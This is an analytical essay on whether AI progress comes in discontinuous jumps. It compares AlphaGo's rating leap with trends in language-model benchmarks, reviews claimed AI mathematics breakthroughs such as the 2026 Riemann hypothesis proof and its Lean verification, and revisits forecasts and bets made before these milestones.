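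The recent burst is a poor baseline for judging AlphaGo. Facebook's program was catching up with stronger programs and set no record. Zen reportedly improved because its programmers had added neural networks, so a trend that includes Zen already reflects part of the method being tested. The slow rate is also a poor baseline because it rests on a single step in rank. A rate of one dan a year fits the longer history best. By that measure, the version that played Fan Hui was about five years ahead of the trend, and the version that played in Seoul was about eight years ahead.

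Choosing the Lee match instead of the Fan match as the endpoint therefore adds almost three years to the jump, although the matches were only five months apart. The Fan match is the right endpoint for dating when a program reached professional level. The Lee match is the natural choice for the first sense of "AlphaGo moment", the public defeat of the best humans.

People who look at the same record still disagree about how big a jump AlphaGo was. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, an essay on how quickly AI passes through the human range, calls it "a pretty big leap" after gradual improvement. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky about how to forecast AI, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating the jump. Almost any record looks smooth on some scale, so a sceptic who picks the measure after the event can easily make a jump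 look gradual. DeepMind's internal versions, for example, may well have improved gradually, but nobody outside the company could have extrapolated from ratings they had never seen.

### What hardware and effort contributed

Brundage mainly objected that people were comparing programs with very different computing resources. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on 8, while the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Brundage concluded that hardware had played a critical part, and that it was unclear how much better AlphaGo was than earlier programs on equal hardware.

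The one-GPU result is unusual, however. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, the next six added 152, and going from 8 to 176 added 250. AlphaGo normally ran its policy and value networks on separate GPUs, so sharing one probably caused a bottleneck. DeepMind also gave AlphaGo two seconds per move in this hardware study, compared with five for Crazy Stone in the main tournament. With only two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone. By this reckoning, the large cluster accounts for about a third of the Fan Hui version's lead.

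Even 809 points does not measure the method alone, because Crazy Stone had no GPUs. But Crazy Stone was not designed to use them, and part of what makes a method good is that it plays better with more hardware. As Brundage suggested, running Crazy Stone on a cluster like AlphaGo's would have been a fairer comparison.

He also extrapolated DeepMind's hardware results to about five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating of around 3,500. He took this to be roughly Lee Sedol's level, so more thinking time alone might have been enough to win in Seoul. The projection assumed that extra computing would keep helping at the same rate. DeepMind actually had a better program by the time of the match. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the Seoul version at 3,739 with only five seconds per move. But that version ran on 48 of Google's AI chips instead of 176 GPUs, so its rating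 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better networks and how much from better hardware.

Hardware use was also rising in AI outside Go. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that the computing used in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between those two systems, or roughly tenfold a year. Better chips contributed, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

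Brundage wanted to adjust for effort as well. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two on its program. DeepMind could also draw on a large collection of human games. The adjustment is useful for judging AlphaGo's method, because it subtracts what a bigger team would have achieved with the old method. But a forecast of when a program will beat a champion should not adjust for team size, because hiring 20 experts makes the result come sooner.

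Brundage wrote in the essay that he would raise his estimate of how far such methods could go if they reached comparable strength from self-play alone, or superhuman play in other games with the same kinds of network. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had achieved both by the end of 2017. These later results were better evidence about the method than any adjustment to the Fan Hui ratings could have been.

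### Reasoning models on general measures

Language models have no equivalent of a Go tournament, so researchers track their performance with collections of tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A newer estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has roughly held.

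These figures imply an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, so at that rate the best model would have reached about 140 by December 2024 and about 153 by September 2026. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, about four months ahead of the trend. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored 167 in September 2026, about 1.7 years ahead. The estimate is rough because the projection starts from GPT-4 alone and depends on how good that model was for its time. But it suggests that progress sped up without any single model making a jump like AlphaGo's.

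METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

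GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. Had that doubled every 196 days, the best model would have reached about 78 minutes by August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, about nine months ahead of that trend. The 196-day average includes the recent fast years, so GPT-5's lead over the earlier, slower trend must be larger.

In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is a small setback, because a quantity that doubles every 89 days makes up a 20% cut in about a month. Even with the full 20% cut, GPT-5 would still be about seven months ahead. Later readings give a slower pace than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months, using the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds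 itself* (June 2026) also gives roughly four months. Both rates are still much faster than the long-run average.

METR's figures can't show whether progress has sped up again, slowed down or stayed on trend with the newest models. In May 2026, its tracker listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the model's limit from the fitted curve.

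Reasoning models' leads look small beside AlphaGo's, partly because language models were already improving quickly. With the horizon doubling every 196 days, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 400,000, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to about 12 years of full-time work for a person. Years of progress are useful for comparing a result with earlier ones in the same field, but a poor way to rank advances in different fields.

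### Whether reasoning training caused the faster pace

The timing fits reasoning training only loosely. OpenAI released its first preview of o1 in September 2024, five months after the change of pace in Epoch's index. Reasoning training could still be the cause, since a date fitted to a few record-setting models can easily be wrong by several months, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

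Developers were also using more computing power, preparing better data and spending far more money. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer. Some of their lead may therefore come from that extra computing power, like the points AlphaGo gained from extra GPUs.

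Epoch's index has risen faster than before for about two years. A one-time improvement would have raised scores and then left them growing at the old rate. The sustained faster growth suggests a cause that developers could keep increasing, such as the amount of reasoning training, but rising general spending would produce the same pattern.

Comparing versions of the same base model gives better evidence of what caused a gain. DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero leave little doubt that reasoning training can produce large gains in mathematics. It is still unknown how much of the gains across all the tests in a general index come from reasoning training. To measure that, a company would have to publish each new model's scores before and after reasoning training, along with the computing used for each stage.

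### Two scores for one model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and reports that humans can solve every puzzle. The best AI score at release was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply, but there was no earlier trend to break. AI Impacts leaves out the first progress on a new measure for this reason, and also asks whether anyone had worked on the measure before. Companies had little time to work on ARC-AGI-3 before its first scores came out, so some of the improvement may have come from companies starting to pay attention to it.

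Astra also received a second score that day, 99.9%, which the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and returns its actions. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies' models. The harness used for the 99.9% had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

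Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, more than the 32-point difference between Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness. The effect looks even larger when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score. From March to September, the best models reduced the shortfall from 99.5 points to 37.3, a factor of less than three. The second harness reduced it from 37.3 to 0.1, a factor of more than 300, with the same model.

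The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5, because both models used the same software. The 99.9% score better shows what Astra can do with tools built for it. AlphaGo's ratings involve the same choice, because the same networks received very different ratings on different hardware.

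## Single results claimed as an AlphaGo moment, from 2025 to the Riemann hypothesis

People who ask whether a new AI method will have an AlphaGo moment usually mean one striking result, like the win in Seoul, rather than a faster trend. The strongest candidate so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. The proof is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians don't yet know how original its ideas are, and outsiders can't tell which training method made it possible.

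A Go match has an undisputed winner, but a research result takes more checking. It may contain an error, or someone may have published it before. The decisive ideas may have come from the people involved rather than the AI, and experts learn little from a result they can't follow. Even a result with none of these problems may owe more to computing power than to a new way of training. Two much-discussed claims from 2025 had several of these problems.

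### A system for designing neural networks

In July 2025 Yixiu Liu, Yang Nan and colleagues posted a paper titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their system, ASI-Arch, used language models to design new ones. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Designs with "linear attention" keep a running summary instead, so the work only doubles, but they usually lose some accuracy. ASI-Arch looked for better linear-attention designs.

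In each experiment, a language model proposed a change to an existing design and wrote the code for it. The system then trained a small network with the new design, and another language model analysed the result to guide later proposals. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of GPU time, the researchers reported 106 designs that they considered state of the art. They likened these designs to Move 37 and called the system artificial superintelligence for AI research.

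Critics pointed out that the networks and the improvements were small. ASI-Arch first tried its ideas on networks with 20 million parameters and retested the promising ones with 340 million, while leading commercial models had hundreds of billions. The best designs beat human designs by roughly one percentage point on average, and improvements that small often disappear in larger networks. A language model also supplied part of each design's score during the search, which is a much weaker check than the result of a Go game.

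The paper also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs rose almost in a straight line with computing time. Any search that succeeds at a constant rate produces a straight line, and here the rate was about one success per 190 GPU hours. ASI-Arch used existing language models that followed prompts. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, they did not learn from the system's own discoveries, so the project provides little evidence about reasoning training.

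The researchers used a language model to trace where the ideas in the successful designs came from. It attributed about half to human papers, most of the rest to ASI-Arch's own earlier experiments, and fewer than a tenth to neither. Plenty of good engineering draws on a similar mix of sources and doesn't need a comparison with Move 37.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Weil deleted his post.

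The solutions were correct, so a verifier could not have caught the mistake. To establish that a proof is new, someone has to know the literature or search it thoroughly. Finding a forgotten solution is useful to mathematicians, especially if the paper containing it describes the problem in different terms, but it is an achievement in search.

OpenAI had a better claim seven months later, in May 2026, when, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, one of its models resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. No language model had settled a somewhat famous open problem before.

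### Claude's bound on the zeta zeros

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that in 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the formula's errors to what is now called the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros, the inputs for which it equals zero, determine how much the true count differs from the estimate. They are complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane, with the real part as the horizontal coordinate. Some zeros fall at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of one-half, so they lie on one vertical line.

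If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a large number x is off by at most about the square root of x times a slowly growing factor. There are about 25 million billion primes below 10¹⁸, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 1.7 billion. The actual error is about 22 million. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many, so checking them individually could not prove the hypothesis.

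Mathematicians had made partial progress by proving that at least a certain fraction of the zeros lie on the line. Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that more than a third do, and over the next half-century others raised the figure only to 41.6%. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. His messages during that time were mostly encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

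The proof combines recent research on the spacing of the zeros with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. It represents both the zeros on the line and those off it in one algebraic object, where they count with opposite signs, and then uses an inequality to limit how many can be off the line. Such inequalities depend on a simple fact about totals. If a list of numbers adds up to 60 and their squares also add up to 60, at least 60 of the numbers must be non-zero. If fewer were non-zero, they would have to be larger, and their squares would add up to more than 60. The corresponding totals for the zeros come from known facts about primes.

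This result does well on most of the tests that the 2025 claims failed. Anthropic published a version that Lean can check, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. The model had also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had found the result before, the step missing from the Erdős announcement. Two Anthropic mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, wrote a short version for experts, so others can learn the argument. People contributed little during the work itself, but the proof relies heavily on research that people had already published. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

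### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, has offered one million dollars for each since 2000. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the French mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". Another of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. It asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

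On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a blow-up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents (copies of an unreleased OpenAI model that act with little supervision) worked on the problem, and that the proof passed a check in Lean. According to Mint, the work took 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that equals about a century of continuous work for one agent.

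The company's agents built on earlier work by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that the pair had worked out a possible way to break the equations by using an outside force on the fluid. Most experts had ignored that part of the problem because they assumed it made no difference. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the idea about a year before the announcement, working with Alpöge and Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction.

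Buckmaster alleged that news of their method had reached OpenAI, and that the company had then finished the work with a single prompt. OpenAI denied the allegations. Lean can't settle the dispute, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where the idea came from. The origin of the idea matters for judging the model because experts had looked elsewhere for decades, so a hint to concentrate on the outside force would have removed much of the difficulty.

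Mathematicians also seem less sure of this proof than of the later Riemann proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli report based on the BBC's. It says that claims about OpenAI's use of earlier work added to the scepticism.

On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force. By late November, nobody outside the team had confirmed it. The Hindustan Times noted that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

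Buckmaster called OpenAI's result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning that it would change how people think about machines, as the chess match did. The comparison may be more apt than he intended, because Deep Blue's win also didn't show that its method would work on other problems.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

A month later OpenAI released about 700 mathematical results at once. One of them, announced on 6 October, was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real parts between 0 and 1, but they couldn't rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts stay at least some fixed distance below 1. If that distance were 0.1, the error in estimating the number of primes below x would grow no faster than roughly x to the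 power 0.9, compared with x to the power 0.5 under the full Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI published a 199-page explanation that the AI had written, and mathematicians could begin to study it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the result was "a colossal shock" and that he had never expected to see it in his lifetime. But he found many familiar ideas in the proof. He said people had toyed with them but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

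His description fits what we would expect from the small experiments on combining skills. It doesn't show whether the model succeeded by better judging which ideas to combine or by trying far more combinations than a person could.

### What the Lean checkers certified

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a four-page note on his website. The note came with about 17 million lines of Lean, the language AlphaProof also used, but no conventional paper. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read all the code.

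The length is a poor measure of how complicated the argument is. Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, explains that a formal proof can be much longer than the human version, and that mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the "de Bruijn factor". Alpöge has said that the code "is full of garbage" and that he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

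Many outlets reported that Claude's explanation in ordinary language, which Alpöge called unreadable "slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages. The figure is doubtful because IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it. At 68 lines per page, the Lean code alone would fill 250,000 pages.

No one has to read the code to check it, because Lean's small core program, the kernel, tests every step against a few basic axioms. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written independent versions in other languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them.

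The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved to reject every incorrect argument. They also checked an exported copy that contained no active code, in case the original files included something designed to fool the software.

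A kernel can't detect a proof of the wrong theorem. If someone had defined the zeta function incorrectly, the code could be valid without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Two comparison tools therefore checked that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Hong Kong report, adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checked all 175,187 files. He found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no additional unproven assumptions. By contrast, the Hindustan Times report on the two November proofs says that no outsider had compared the theorem with the real problem.

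Sutherland's check also covered a broader theorem, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function, and mathematicians use them to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Keating considers the broader theorem "vastly more important" than the original. It doesn't cover every function for which mathematicians have conjectured a similar result.

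Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). After so many independent checks, an error in the proof is very unlikely. These checks are stronger evidence of correctness than most human proofs have a day, or even a year, after publication.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

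Only Alpöge has described in detail how the work was divided. He says that he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The blogger thezvi quotes the main passages in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The approach descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new way to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler branch of mathematics. There, the hypothesis comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, even when each root is counted with its multiplicity, the number of times the polynomial vanishes there. If one can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes 50 times at every solution, there can be at most 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 solutions. A higher multiplicity at the same degree gives a tighter limit.

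Mathematicians show that a polynomial vanishes many times at a point by differentiating it repeatedly. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in this way, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes. Alpöge says he was working on combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. New ideas from the toy setting led them to consider chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain stands in for one unit of multiplicity.

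Claude then suggested that, for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have about as many links as the square root of X, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and says there were tens of comparable steps. He warns in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

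Both contributions appear to have been large. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. Alpöge was an unusually skilled mathematician. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he won the prize for America's top young mathematics researcher, took a doctorate at Princeton, and said after his first degree that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis.

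The August attempt provides a rough comparison. Claude was then working with a non-mathematician who mostly sent encouragement, and it improved a related bound but did not prove the hypothesis. It proved the hypothesis within about six weeks when Alpöge chose the direction. His guidance may have made the difference, but Anthropic may also have had a better model by then, and the August sessions lasted only days.

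OpenAI's work had also appeared in between. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement of 6 October about a determinant named after Stepanov and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. An important lead may therefore have come from an OpenAI model, which would make the proof the work of one mathematician and two companies' models. An earlier Hindustan Times report, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that he praised OpenAI's "good taste" in mathematics in his statement.

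### Masullo's unfinished proof

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a second possible proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and had shown it to others months earlier. His draft is about 940 pages long and takes a completely different approach.

Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, according to a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. But Masullo says the paper is "in no way in a state that is fit for submission" and that he still has many imperfections to fix. He avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him.

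If Masullo's draft is right, Alpöge and Claude's proof will still be correct and, as far as anyone knows, independent. The draft would show that one person could also reach the result, given 12 years, so Claude's advantage would be mainly speed, at least on this problem. But long proofs of famous conjectures often fail at a gap their authors considered minor, and nobody has checked Masullo's argument in Lean.

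### Whether this was mathematics' Move 37

Kit Yates, a British mathematician, thinks the Riemann proof may be mathematics' Move 37. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, predicts that people will look back on it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. That description is closer to the public defeat of the best humans than to Karpathy's definition of Move 37, which requires an act whose brilliance experts at first fail to see. Go professionals in Seoul saw the move and misjudged it, whereas mathematicians know that the Riemann proof works but have hardly seen its steps. The square-root chain is the best candidate for a single surprising idea, but specialists can't say whether it was brilliant, or even necessary, until they understand the whole argument.

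Keating's first impression supports Yates's view. He called the proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann result and thought it used "completely different ingredients". But he had looked at it only briefly, and its ideas could differ from those in OpenAI's proof without being new to mathematics.

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. The second possibility now looks more likely. IBTimes Australia reports that early reviewers see the core of the proof as a way to apply methods from the simpler setting to the whole numbers. Mathematicians had wanted such a connection for decades, so it would be a major discovery even if both areas were already familiar. James Maynard, another Fields medallist,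 says it is too early to know how much of the proof is deep new theory and how much is existing technique.

Tao has been harsher since the proof appeared. Kanjilal (2026), in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, quotes him: "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Tao compared the work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he had argued in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that solving problems is only a means to wider ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms mathematics.

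The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, collects similar objections from other mathematicians. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn’t answer it at all". Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. His complaint is about Alpöge's conduct, and it would apply even if the proof turned out to contain many new ideas.

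Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release. He borrowed another mathematician's image and compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book. Alpöge had not claimed to have written it in the traditional way, Calegari said, and others could now begin to understand it.

The strip-mining comparison would be fair if the proof stayed unreadable. Go players were in a similar position after 2016, when they had AlphaGo's games but no explanations, and they still learned a great deal from studying the games. Mathematicians have an advantage because every step of the proof is available and Lean can check whether a simplified version still works. Rubinstein has already circulated a draft guide to the methods, and Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly. But the Riemann proof may take months or years to understand,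 whereas a Go player could try one of AlphaGo's moves the next day.

The Clay Institute is waiting too. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, followed by a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In late November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. Its president, Martin Bridson, had called the announcement one of "historic significance", but in early December he told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes him as saying, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." The delay isn't evidence for or against the proof, since no solution could have met the two-year rule by then.

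### Why the proofs don't show which method worked

The companies have disclosed little about how they trained the models behind these results. Anthropic's August post gives the prompts, the number of tokens and the number of copies that worked together, but not the training. Alpöge's note did not specify which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, although later reports call it an internal or unreleased version. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper that profiled Alpöge. Reports on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result describe the agents and how long they ran, but not how the company trained the model.

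These models have almost certainly had some form of reasoning training, since all the leading developers use it. But they were also trained on an enormous amount of mathematical writing, and they ran as many copies for long periods, with tools and, in Alpöge's case, expert guidance. Any of these could have been essential. According to Globes, the BBC reported estimates that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing to work on such problems, far more than academic mathematicians can afford.

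The verifier makes it even harder to credit the training for a proof. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps, and a model gets each step right on one attempt in ten. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If Lean can check each step separately, the model can retry each step until it passes, and it needs about 10,000 attempts in total. A better training method that doubled the success rate per step would cut this to about 5,000, but the finished proof would look just as impressive with either method.

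Lean can reject a false step in a proof, but it doesn't show whether a correct step helps to complete the proof. Someone or something still has to choose which approach to take, and better training could matter most for that choice. Alpöge says he helped with it.

In the small experiments on reasoning training, base models often caught up with trained ones when both had hundreds of attempts. The systems behind the 2026 proofs could make far more attempts and check many of them. Nobody knows whether a base model could have found the same proofs with enough computing power.

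As with DeepMind's work outside games, the companies choose which results to announce, so the solved problems may just be the ones that suited the models. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who debated AlphaGo Zero with Hanson, pointed out that people had named it in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It was also solved earlier than most forecasters had expected.

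Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the methods should generalise to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. The proof alone can't establish that, because the company has not described its methods. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Anthropic could use its August task to compare versions of the model from before and after reasoning training, provided both predate the published bound. That task suits this comparison better than the Riemann proof because people intervened little and Lean can check the answers. Each version would need many runs, since one success in two sessions doesn't show whether a model finds such a result half the time or one time in a thousand.

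## Forecasts and bets made before the milestones fell

Hassabis considered AlphaGo remarkable partly because it won a decade earlier than many people had predicted. AI also reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before most forecasters expected. Reaching a milestone early is some evidence of a new method, but it may only mean that the forecasts were poor. Forecasts about AI have often been wrong in both directions.

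### Go

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. Silver and Hassabis wrote that other experts had also expected it to take at least ten years. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016. Brundage cites an extrapolation that put superhuman play in 2015, which was closer than the experts' estimates.

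In January 2016, Coulom said, "It happened faster than I thought," in a *Wired* report that Guess quotes. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". *Wired* also reported that leading AI experts outside Google had doubted earlier that month whether a breakthrough would come soon. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in private by then.

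Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, and he lost 4–1. His forecast was reasonable for the program whose games he had seen. If Lee's rating was about 3,500, the figure Brundage used, the Elo formula gives him an 89% chance of winning each game against the version that beat Fan Hui, or an average of between four and five wins in five games. Against the Seoul version, it gives him a 20% chance per game, or an average of one win in five. The agreement with the actual score is partly luck, because DeepMind measured AlphaGo's ratings at five seconds per move. But Lee's main error was probably to judge AlphaGo by games that were five months old.

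### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress, looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They chose whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%. Christiano later treated that figure as exactly 16%. His own estimate had started below 4%. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces a prediction market comment in which he says he raised it after looking at real problems and medal thresholds.

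In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores. The prediction market on the question resolved yes, and according to a commenter, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Yudkowsky won, but he hadn't expected an AI to win gold either. He had put the chance at 16%, and Christiano had put it at 8%. Christiano had proposed scoring the bet in bits, where one bit means that the winner gave twice as much probability to what happened, so Yudkowsky earned one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was barely more than Yudkowsky's 84%. A commenter objected that even one bit was too much credit on a question neither man had thought much about, and Christiano largely agreed.

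Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, and that forecast held up. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem depended on the topics and made problem 3 the hardest that year, which AlphaProof failed to solve.

One commenter, who had won a silver medal at the olympiad and served on the jury of a harder contest, had warned that the two forecasts were too close together. Some problems that are hard for students can be solved by long mechanical calculation, so in a lucky year a machine could collect enough points for gold without solving a really difficult problem. Christiano had the same worry and raised his figure for gold because of it.

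### Dates for the Riemann hypothesis

Zvi, the blogger who reproduced Alpöge's account of the proof, also collected forecasts made before it. In July, Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, gave a date in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, it gave about 2035, which Yudkowsky also cites. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Next Millenium Prize Problem Solved by AI* had listed a much later median for the Riemann hypothesis, December 2059, but only 21 people had contributed and it may have been a different question.

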